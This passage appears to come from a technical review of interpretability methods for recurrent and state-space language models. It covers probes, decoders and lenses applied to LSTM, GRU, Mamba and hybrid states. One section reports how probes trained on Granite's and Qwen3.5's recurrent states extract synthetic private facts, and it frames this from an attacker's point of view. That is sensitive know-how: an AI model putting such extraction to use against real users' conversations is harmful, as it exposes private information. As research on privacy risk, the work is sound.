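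A running total ignores word order, but this seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. On Yelp, a classifier that only used word counts scored 93.37%, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM and 95.84% for the GRU. On IMDB film reviews, word counts scored 88.53% and beat all four recurrent networks. The line therefore accounts for most of what these networks do, but not for how they handle phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies such modifiers in a GRU trained on an artificial task where "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four words and "extremely" strengthens that of the next one. Besides a direction with an eigenvalue near 1, the network had separate, quickly decaying directions for the two modifiers.

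*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that networks that sort text into $N$ classes tend to have resting states in the shape of an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that the linear approximation had an error of around 10% for a single step. These errors accumulated over a document, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. The time constants describe how the state behaves near the line, but they can't replace the network.

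### Memory that exists only while noise arrives

Fixed-point analysis sets the input to zero, so it can miss memory that depends on input. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They trained simple recurrent networks, given only random noise as input, to produce sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model. Such a model switches at random among a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities.

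Without noise, a network imitating hidden states always settled at a single fixed point, although one might expect it to have a resting state for each hidden state. With noise, the state of a network imitating two hidden states moved around a closed loop. It lingered in two slow regions that favoured different outputs and moved quickly between them, so its position on the loop served as the hidden state.

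The team traced the switches to two groups of three "kick neurons", which become active as the state leaves a slow region. Silencing these neurons, or removing the noise that reached them through other units, trapped the state where it was. Doubling their activity made the state overshoot the opposite region.

Analyzing the one fixed point would have revealed no memory of which hidden state the network was imitating. Fixed-point analysis worked for sentiment because neutral words had little effect and the average word vector was almost zero, so zero input was close to ordinary reading. Before applying the method elsewhere, a researcher has to check whether the network behaves similarly with and without input.

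### Sequences stored by magnitude

A line attractor stores a quantity along a fixed direction, but a network can also store several items along the same direction at different scales. Suppose it stores the digits 3, 1 and 4 as the number 3.14. The 3 is easy to read, but each later digit becomes readable only after the earlier ones are subtracted. Subtracting 3 leaves 0.14, in which the 1 is the largest part, and subtracting 0.1 leaves 0.04, which gives the 4.

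In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a vector version of this in small GRUs. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeated them. In a 64-unit network, the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale. A symbol had the same direction at every position, and its size indicated its position. When the network output a symbol and read it back in, it could remove that symbol's contribution and expose the next. The team calls these onion representations.

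This saves space. Giving every symbol its own direction at every position would take 270 directions, while storage by magnitude needs only 30.

Csordás and colleagues tested the explanation by editing the state in ways that should make the network repeat a sequence with one or more symbols changed. They compared edits based on three hypotheses about how the state stores symbols.

| Units in the GRU | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each neighbouring pair | Magnitude |
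|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The 64-unit network responded correctly only to edits by magnitude. When the team fixed the scaling across positions instead of learning it, accuracy fell to 21%. Standard probes, including a nonlinear one, failed to read all the symbols at once from this network, but a decoder that removed the symbols one after another recovered the complete sequence from the state.

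A successful edit is not enough to identify a network's storage format. The 1,024-unit network stores each position in its own directions, yet edits by magnitude still worked 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that its gates also close in order, so scaling by position approximates the real pattern. It therefore helps to test rival explanations on the same network.

Storing items by magnitude suits a network that recalls them in a fixed order, but it can't provide direct access to an arbitrary item, which associative recall requires. The larger GRUs also tended to store items in separate directions instead. The team did not test state-space models, but a steady decay leaves older writes at smaller scales, so similar storage is conceivable in those models.

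### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

Recurrent states can also contain information about what a network is going to do. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a network with 1.29 million parameters that had learned the game by trial and error. Its three recurrent layers each hold 64 numbers for every square of a 10-by-10 grid, 19,200 in total.

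A linear probe predicted from these numbers which way a box would next move from a given square. It was more than 90% accurate up to 50 moves ahead. When the team edited the state to change the probe's prediction, the box went the new way in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failures came from pushes that would have trapped the box, which the network avoided. The success rate was 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

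A similar probe for the player's own moves scored 72 out of 100 for prediction, compared with 86 for the box probe, but edits made with it worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. Much of what this probe detects apparently has little influence on the next move. In most cases, the network also replaced a poor plan with a better one once the team stopped editing, so it keeps revising the plan based on the current board.

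In a 2025 follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the plans without a probe. The layers' outputs have 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. In a channel for rightward pushes, a high value on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there. The team identified 59 channels that hold future paths of the boxes or the player.

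To check these labels, they repeatedly erased what selected channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the latest observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Direct edits to the channels for the player's moves succeeded in 53.2% of cases, far more often than edits through the earlier probe. For box moves, success rose only slightly, from 82.5% to 86.3%.

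The network's weights contain small filters that extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and delete it. If two routes are equally good, both appear in the state until one suppresses the other. The 2024 study had found no evidence of several plans at once, which shows that a probe's output can leave out important information.

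This account also led to a successful prediction. When the team strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. They found the same mechanisms in four other trained networks. Even so, 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained.

### Applying these methods to large matrix states

The Sokoban network's state is unusually easy to read because every number in it belongs to a particular square. A language model's state has no such map and is much larger. Qwen3.5-2B's state has about 3,600 numbers for every unit that Lakretz and colleagues tested. Setting each number to zero in turn would take a great deal of computation and probably reveal little.

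Single entries are also less natural units in a matrix state than in an LSTM, where each cell has its own gates. In Gated DeltaNet, applying the same rotation to all of a head's keys and queries would change the entries of its state but none of its outputs. The recurrence therefore gives no reason to expect one row to represent one thing. Kimi Delta Attention gives each row its own decay, so examining individual rows makes more sense there.

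Fixed-point analysis has a different limitation, because the fixed points of a layer that is writing nothing don't show what it retains while it processes text. If the layer has decay, its state shrinks towards zero, so the only fixed point is an empty memory. In plain linear attention, the state stays the same, so every state is a fixed point.

The eigenvalues of individual updates can also mislead, because the transition changes from token to token. Take a two-dimensional delta-rule layer that writes at full strength without decay. Each update erases old content along its key and keeps the rest, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 1 whatever the key. If two successive tokens have the same key, old content perpendicular to that key survives both updates. If their keys are perpendicular, the second update erases all the old content that the first one left.

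A researcher can instead multiply the recorded transitions between two tokens to see exactly how much old content survives in one layer on one text. This is more practical than the size of the state suggests, because each transition in Qwen3.5-2B uses a 128-by-128 matrix in each of 288 heads.

It also helped that researchers who studied sentiment, repetition or Sokoban knew in advance what the network had to remember. A language model's state may hold names, topics, grammar and instructions at once, so even an exact calculation of what survives between two tokens isn't enough to interpret the surviving numbers.

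## Probes and decoders trained on the state

A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read information from a model's state, even if researchers don't know what the state's numbers mean. For example, if a thousand conversations each mention one of four cities, a training algorithm can search the resulting states, each labelled with its city, for patterns that distinguish the cities. Larger decoders can produce whole texts from a state.

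### Training and testing a probe

Most probes are linear. The researcher flattens the state into one long vector $s$ and computes a score for each label $c$:

$$z_c=w_c\cdot s+b_c$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ but leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on states from new texts.

A linear probe on the full state of Qwen3.5-2B has 4.7 million weights per label. With a few hundred training states, a probe that large can fit almost any labels, including random ones, so its training accuracy means very little. Researchers usually penalise large weights or give the probe only part of the state. They have to choose that part using only the training data, because choosing it by test results inflates the test score.

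*S0 Tuning* (2026) compresses each Gated DeltaNet state to 64 numbers, fitting the compression only on the training split. On programming problems, a probe for task-relevant information reached an AUC of 0.93 from the recurrent state and 0.90 from the residual stream. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Both figures come from the best-scoring layer, and the paper treats the gap only as directional evidence.

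### Diagnostic classifiers

Researchers who study recurrent networks often call probes diagnostic classifiers, a name that comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). Hupkes and colleagues trained GRUs with 15 units to evaluate nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time, and asked which method the best network had learned. A recursive method solves each bracket separately and stores the outer results for later. A cumulative method keeps a running answer to the whole expression and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number.

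| Last symbol read | Cumulative value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | 6 |
| final bracket | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear models to predict the cumulative and recursive values from the GRU's state. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. The two sets of values sometimes agree, so the 0.52 correlation doesn't show that the network partly uses the recursive method.

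The cumulative method didn't match perfectly either. The probes did poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, and their predictions changed gradually at every symbol, while the true running total changes only at numbers.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained classifiers to predict from an LSTM language model's internal values whether a sentence's main verb should be singular or plural. Classifiers using the second layer's cell state averaged 91% accuracy over the words of a sentence when the LSTM went on to favour the correct verb form, and 65% when it favoured the wrong one.

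They also trained a separate classifier at each word and tested it at the others. Classifiers trained at the subject or the verb did poorly elsewhere, while those trained on the words in between worked at each other's positions. The LSTM apparently stored grammatical number in one format at the subject and in another afterwards. If a probe trained early in a text fails later on, the information may still be there in a different format.

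When the LSTM favoured the wrong verb, the classifier's accuracy at predicting the subject's number from the state fell below 50% after a noun with the opposite number. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the information was gone, but if a two-way classifier is reliably wrong, reversing its answers would beat guessing, so the state must still contain something relevant. Lakretz and colleagues may have found what this is in an LSTM of the same size, where many units tracked the most recent noun and two others kept the subject's number even when the network made an error.

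Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the LSTM used the information the classifiers had found. They paused it after the subject, moved its state slightly in the direction that made the classifier's prediction more correct, and let it continue. Its accuracy on verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences. This shows that the LSTM's predictions depend on the direction the classifier had learned. The method isn't a practical way to improve the model, because it needs the right answer in advance.

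### Control tasks and held-out wording

A probe can also learn a task by itself. If a vector identifies the current word, a probe can learn that "dog" is a noun even if the language model has no general representation of nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for part-of-speech tagging from the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

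| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With linear probes, ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than its first on the real tags (96.6%) but had higher selectivity (31.4).

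*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always keeps the same random tag in a control task. Selectivity has nonetheless remained a standard measure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines it this way.

A control has to test for the shortcut that a particular probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. Recurrent states need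 a similar control because decay makes them vary with the time since an event.

Probes can also take a shortcut by relying on wording. If every training text contains "I live in Paris", a probe may detect that sentence and fail on "Paris has been home for years". Researchers therefore hold out some phrasings for testing. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a stricter test, with 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong kind of task. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a classifier that only counted words.

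Even a probe that passes all these tests doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes predicted a property from an LSTM's internal vectors well above chance, although the property was random noise with respect to the LSTM's task. Networks can encode such properties incidentally, so testing whether the model uses a property requires changing the state, as Giulianelli and colleagues did.

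### Whether Mamba-2 wrote the answer down

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) used probes to test whether two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters fail to recall phone numbers because they don't store them properly. The prompts gave the person's name before the phone book, so the models needed to keep only one entry, but accuracy still declined as the phone book got longer. Putting a "target" marker in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books.

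For the probes, they replaced the phone numbers with one of 20 professions and saved the state at entries after the target. Linear probes read the profession more accurately and from earlier layers when the prompt included the marker. The failures without the marker therefore seemed to come at least partly from how the model updated its state.

Yarden and colleagues then tested this on the phone numbers by copying Mamba's step sizes, which control how strongly it writes each token into its state, between the marked and unmarked prompts. Giving the ten tokens of an unmarked number the step sizes from the marked prompt raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Copying in the other direction lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. This is strong evidence that writing the tokens too weakly caused many of the failures.

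### Reconstructing text from Mamba's state

Researchers can use a probe to test only for properties they chose in advance. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, instead trained decoders to reconstruct the whole text from the state. A pretrained Mamba model with frozen weights processes a passage. A second copy of the model starts from the first model's final recurrent state and convolution window and generates tokens one by one. Training updates only this second copy, the decoder, to reproduce the original passage.

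The team used models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained a separate decoder for each passage length from 4 to 256 tokens. They scored each reconstruction by its overlap with the original, on a scale where 100 is best. For the smallest model, the score fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. At 256 tokens, some kinds of text did far worse than others:

| Text | Overlap score, smallest model |
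|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| Matching tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

They also calculated an omission rate for each kind of token. If a token occurs four times in the original and once in the reconstruction, its omission rate is 75%. In news text, numbers had the highest rate of any part of speech, at 50.8% for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. Organisations had the highest rate among names, at 35.8% and 12.3%. When a number was wrong, most of its characters were usually wrong.

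The state was large enough to store these passages. The smallest model's state has 589,824 numbers, or 2,304 for each token of a 256-token passage. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba retains some tokens poorly because they were rare in its training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct numeral occurred 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner, such as "the", about 16,000 times. Determiners also had the lowest omission rate. The team had no comparable counts for dialects, so they couldn't test this explanation for the tweets.

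The decoder could produce the same pattern without any difference in what Mamba stores. It starts as a trained language model, so it can often guess a missing "the" from the surrounding words, but it can't guess a missing 57. It also learned to reconstruct ordinary text, which could explain part of its failure on random numbers. The 790-million-parameter model beat the 1.4-billion-parameter one at 64 and 256 tokens despite having a smaller state, which suggests the decoders' training affected the scores.

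Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some omissions. They argue that the effect is limited, since the method reproduces known results such as worse recall of longer texts. But longer texts also give the decoder more chances to make errors. According to the paper's text, tokens at the start of a passage were lost up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the figure it cites, later positions had more errors.

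### Private facts in Granite and Qwen3.5

Fu and colleagues' privacy study gives the most detailed probe results for current hybrids. In one experiment, each synthetic person had a private "condition" with four possible values and a private rule that set one of four responses to the command PING. The model was Granite-4.0-H-350M, a small IBM hybrid with 5.5 million numbers in its recurrent state.

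Fu and colleagues gave the probe 8,192 of the state's entries, or 0.149%. They rounded each entry to eight bits and supplied only the number of ones, from 0 to 8. They trained the probe on 96 people and tested it on 32 others, with different wording. In two runs with newly generated people and newly chosen entries, it identified the condition 68.8% and 82.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the response rule every time.

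Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the counts lowered accuracy to around 40% for the condition and 70% for the rule. The 32 most informative entries, chosen using the training data, were enough for 75% accuracy on the condition in both runs. In the first run, these entries were spread over 14 layers. Most of the best entries for reading the rule came from the last two recurrent layers.

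The perfect score on the rule probably overstates how well the state preserves an instruction. The team saved the state after Granite had read the PING command but before it responded, so the state may already have reflected the response the model was about to give.

They avoided this problem with Qwen3.5-2B by saving the state before any private question or command. Each person had a condition, a secret "vault word" and separate rules for three commands. They trained probes on 384 people and tested them on 128 others. All the probes used the same 8,192 entries, 0.174% of the state.

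| What the probe predicted | Guessing | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 25% | 83.6% | 89.1% |
| Vault word | 25% | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Condition and vault word together | 6.25% | 36.7% | 29.7% |
| Rule for PING | 25% | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Rule for STATUS | 25% | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Rule for VERIFY | 25% | 35.2% | 40.6% |
| All three rules together | 1.56% | 7.8% | 10.2% |

The team also chose the number of entries before using any labels for STATUS or VERIFY, because an attacker might not know in advance what to look for. On new people, probes identified those rules 37% and 35% of the time, while the model followed them about 96% of the time. Either the sample missed most of what the state contains about the rules, or the model was reading them from its attention cache.

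The same approach worked for attributes a person never stated. The team ran Qwen3.5-2B on comments by 300 synthetic authors and predicted each author's age from a sample of the state's raw values. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age of the training authors. Probes for sex, relationship status and education also beat guessing the most common answer. The probes may have relied on word choice. That would still reveal private information, but it wouldn't show that the model represents age or education itself.

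Fu and colleagues also inferred private information from the power consumption of hardware running the models.

### Persistence and transplantation

To test how long the information lasts, Fu and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3.5-2B's state at the start of a public conversation and applied them unchanged later in the conversation. After 24 public turns (about 950 tokens), the probes identified the condition 42.2% of the time and the response rule 45.3% of the time. As a control, the team replaced the private condition and removed the original rules but kept the public conversation the same. Accuracy against the original labels fell to 21.1% for the condition and 25.8% for the response rule.

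The public conversation alone therefore can't explain the result. But the probe's accuracy on the condition had fallen since the start. Because the probe was fixed, the drop could mean either that the state had lost the information or that it stored it differently. Training a new probe on the later states would help to distinguish the two.

The result also doesn't show that the recurrent state preserved the information by itself. Qwen3.5-2B still had the private text in its attention cache, so its attention layers could have brought the information back into the residual stream, and later recurrent layers could then have written it to their states again. The first three recurrent layers come before any attention layer, so probing only those layers would rule this out.

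The team tested whether the model uses the recurrent copy by transplanting the state from one history (the donor) into another with a different VERIFY rule, leaving the attention cache in place. The table shows how far this shifted the difference between the model's scores for the donor's answer and the original answer.

| State copied from the donor | Mean shift towards the donor's answer |
|---|---|
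| None (the history's own state copied back) | 0.000 |
| All recurrent layers | 1.811 |
| Last six recurrent layers | 1.756 |
| All recurrent layers and the convolution windows | 1.811 |

The shift favoured the donor's answer in all 384 pairs. The scores are logits, so a shift of 1.811 multiplies the odds of the donor's answer over the original by about six. The mean shift was 2.275 with no public turns in between and 1.587 with 24. The recurrent state therefore affected the model's preference even when the attention cache contained a conflicting rule.

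Fu and colleagues don't report how often the answer changed. If the model had favoured the original answer by five logits, a shift of 1.8 wouldn't have changed it. In Granite, transplanting the recurrent state shifted the logit difference by 7.47, but the team did this after the command, when the state may already have contained information about the answer.

### What the decoder contributes

Choosing among four labels is easier than recovering an unknown secret. A four-label probe extracts at most two bits per conversation, while a random ten-digit phone number contains about 33. Fu and colleagues' probe for the vault word could output only the four words used in its training, so its accuracy doesn't show whether anyone could recover an arbitrary password.

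The probes also need labelled histories from the same model to learn which differences between states matter. An attacker who knows the model could create such histories, but real conversations are more varied than synthetic ones built from templates. Testing a probe on people and wording held out of training shows that it can handle new templated examples, but not how well it would work on ordinary conversations.

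Hossain and colleagues' decoder, by contrast, can produce any text, but it adds much more information of its own. One way to measure this would be to give it the state from an unrelated passage and see how much of the original text it still appeared to recover. Fu and colleagues' matched conversations serve a similar purpose for their probes.

A trained decoder may also read information that the model itself cannot use. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact retrieval fell to zero when Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 had to answer from the recurrent state alone. Other methods need no labelled facts. For example, the lenses in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) use derivatives to estimate how a change in the state would affect the model's later residual stream.

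## Translating the state into words with lenses

A lens turns an internal vector into a ranked list of words and, unlike a probe, needs no labelled examples. Researchers designed the three main lenses for the residual stream, but one now also works on recurrent states.

### The logit lens

To score the vocabulary, a language model multiplies its final residual-stream vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this step early, to the vector $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer:

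$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling of the vector. The true final vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, this assumes a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

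The assumption often fails in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in the transformers BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured certain words regardless of the text. Its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the paper's comparison differed from each other by less than 0.01 bits.

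A vector can contain useful information even when the lens output is unreadable. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to a compressed version of Mamba-2. At layer 3, a classifier identified the category of a prompt with 94% accuracy, but the lens returned fragments such as "dust" and "undle". At layer 33, the accuracy was 98% and the lens returned "located", "author" and "symbol".

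### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Belrose and colleagues train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible, and they leave the model unchanged. Because the target is the model's own output, training does little to push the lens toward facts that the model hasn't learned. The method assumes that a single matrix and offset can convert a layer's format to the final one in every context.

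Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested the tuned lens on recurrent models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* The lens relies on a residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. They trained lenses for three Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. At every layer, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

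Mamba differed from the other models in its earliest layers, where the lenses returned the input tokens. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, so a vector that has barely changed still decodes to its own token. These lenses show how Mamba's prediction develops from layer to layer, but they don't decode its recurrent state.

### The Jacobian lens

A lens trained to match the final output, such as the tuned lens, may miss the model's intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country shaped like a boot. If a middle layer contains enough information to predict "euro", training rewards the tuned lens for showing "euro" rather than "Italy". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps in this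 way.

Their alternative, published in July 2026, is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here it gives the effect of a small change in each entry of an intermediate vector on each entry of the final one. The lens averages these matrices:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

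The average covers a thousand prompts, every position $t$ in them, and the current and later positions $t'$. A word therefore ranks high if the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to output it now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

For example, suppose the output direction for "Seattle" is (1, 0) and the one for "blue" is (0, 1), but a middle layer represents Seattle as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two coordinates. The logit lens decodes the middle vector as "blue". The Jacobian lens decodes it as "Seattle" because the Jacobian of the later layers includes the swap.

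In a real model the later layers are nonlinear, so their Jacobian changes with the context, but the lens uses an average Jacobian and assumes it is a good approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives nonlinearity as one reason for the lens's systematic bias and its failure in early layers. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid compared Mamba-2's Jacobians across 200 texts. The average matrix was much more representative in late layers. The average similarity between texts was 0.03 at the first layer and 0.54 at layer 56 of 64, where 0 means that two matrices are unrelated and 1 means that they point the same way.

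A poorly chosen lens can also make a model look as if it has computed nothing. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, a transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the model's final output showed punctuation throughout the first three passes. Separate lenses, each aimed at the end of one pass, showed meaningful content from the second pass onwards.

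### From the residual stream to the recurrent state

To read a recurrent state, Wang and Reid take derivatives with respect to the state instead of the residual stream. They do this in two ways. Let $s_{\ell,t}$ be the state of layer $\ell$ just after its update at token $t$, and let $Z$ be the sum of the model's final residual-stream vectors over the prompt. The layer reads its state through a matrix $C_{\ell,t}$, which contributes to an output $y_{\ell,t}$. The two lenses are

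$$J_\ell^{\text{full}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad J_\ell^{\text{read}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_{\ell,t}}\,C_{\ell,t}\right]$$

The full-path lens counts every way the current state can affect the model's output, including through the layer's own later states. The readout-only lens counts only what the layer reads from its state at the current token, although this can still affect later tokens through higher layers.

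Suppose the state is a single number that decays by a factor of 0.9 per token. The layer ignores it at the current token and reads it at full strength at the next one, which is the last. The readout-only derivative is 0 and the full-path derivative is 0.9. In general, if $r_t$ is the readout-only derivative at token $t$ and $A_{t+1}$ is the next transition, the full-path derivative is

$$g_t=r_t+g_{t+1}A_{t+1}$$

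The full-path lens can thus pick up content that the layer is keeping for later.

Wang and Reid fitted both lenses on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each cut to at most 128 tokens. They skipped the first 16 tokens and the last one, so the full-path lens covers effects over at most about 110 tokens. The resulting matrices map a state into the same format as the final residual stream.

They applied the method to Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion, and two versions of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion. For comparison, they tested the transformer Pythia-2.8B and Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token.

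### Recovering concepts that the prompt doesn't name

The main test uses prompts with a known intermediate concept, such as the country in the boot riddle. For each concept, Wang and Reid take the best rank $r$ that a lens gives it at any layer. A single concept's score is approximately

$$1-\frac{\log_{10} r}{2}$$

for ranks from 1 to 100, and zero beyond that. Rank 1 scores 1, rank 10 scores 0.5 and rank 100 scores 0. An average of 0.5 could mean that every concept ranked tenth, or that half ranked first and the rest fell outside the top 100. The score measures whether the lens finds the concept, and the model doesn't have to answer the question correctly.

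The table gives the scores for Mamba-2. The state column uses the full-path lens. The last column uses the sum of the converted residual and state vectors, each first scaled to length one.

| Task | Residual, logit lens | Residual, tuned lens | Residual, Jacobian lens | State, Jacobian lens | Residual and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
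| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens beat all three residual lenses on every task. The residual Jacobian lens does badly on arithmetic, so comparing only the two Jacobian columns overstates the state lens's lead there. The state lens scored 0.795 on arithmetic, which is 0.335 above the residual Jacobian lens but only 0.129 above the tuned lens.

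Taking the best of 63 layers gives any lens many chances to succeed by luck, so Wang and Reid also shuffled the state's entries before applying the lens. The multihop score fell to 0.021 and the arithmetic score to 0.164, so chance explains little of either result. The poetry result is less convincing because shuffling only lowered the score from 0.101 to 0.049.

On multihop questions, the combined score of 0.679 is well above the score for either source alone, which suggests that the residual stream and the state reveal partly different concepts. The improvement depends on the scaling. Without the scaling, the sum of the two converted vectors still beat the residual Jacobian lens on all six tasks, but it beat the state lens on only two.

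The other models gave similar but weaker results. The better of the two state lenses beat the residual Jacobian lens on five of six tasks for Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and on four for the other version. This comparison favours the state, because Wang and Reid chose the better state lens separately for each task. In all three generations of Mamba, concepts from the multihop, multilingual and arithmetic tasks were easiest to find at an earlier layer in the state than in the residual stream.

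### The Space Needle and the emerald

One prompt in Wang and Reid's study is "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". The answer is Canada. The prompt never mentions Seattle, where the Space Needle stands, but both the residual lens and the state lens decode "Seattle" when Mamba-2 reaches the end of "Needle".

At layer 28, the state lens then ranks "Seattle" first at every token until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" falls out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the final token. A researcher who looked only at the residual stream could have concluded that Mamba-2 had lost the city and computed it again.

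A question about emeralds gives the opposite result. Mamba-2 correctly answers 5 when asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never enters the state lens's top 100. The model may have worked out the month only when it needed it, or the state may have contained the month in a form the lens can't decode.

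Wang and Reid selected these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is. Reading "Seattle" from the model's state also doesn't prove that the model used the city to reach its answer. Mamba-2 could have gone directly from the Space Needle to Washington and then to Canada, with Seattle present in the model's state as a related fact.

### List words in Mamba and in transformers

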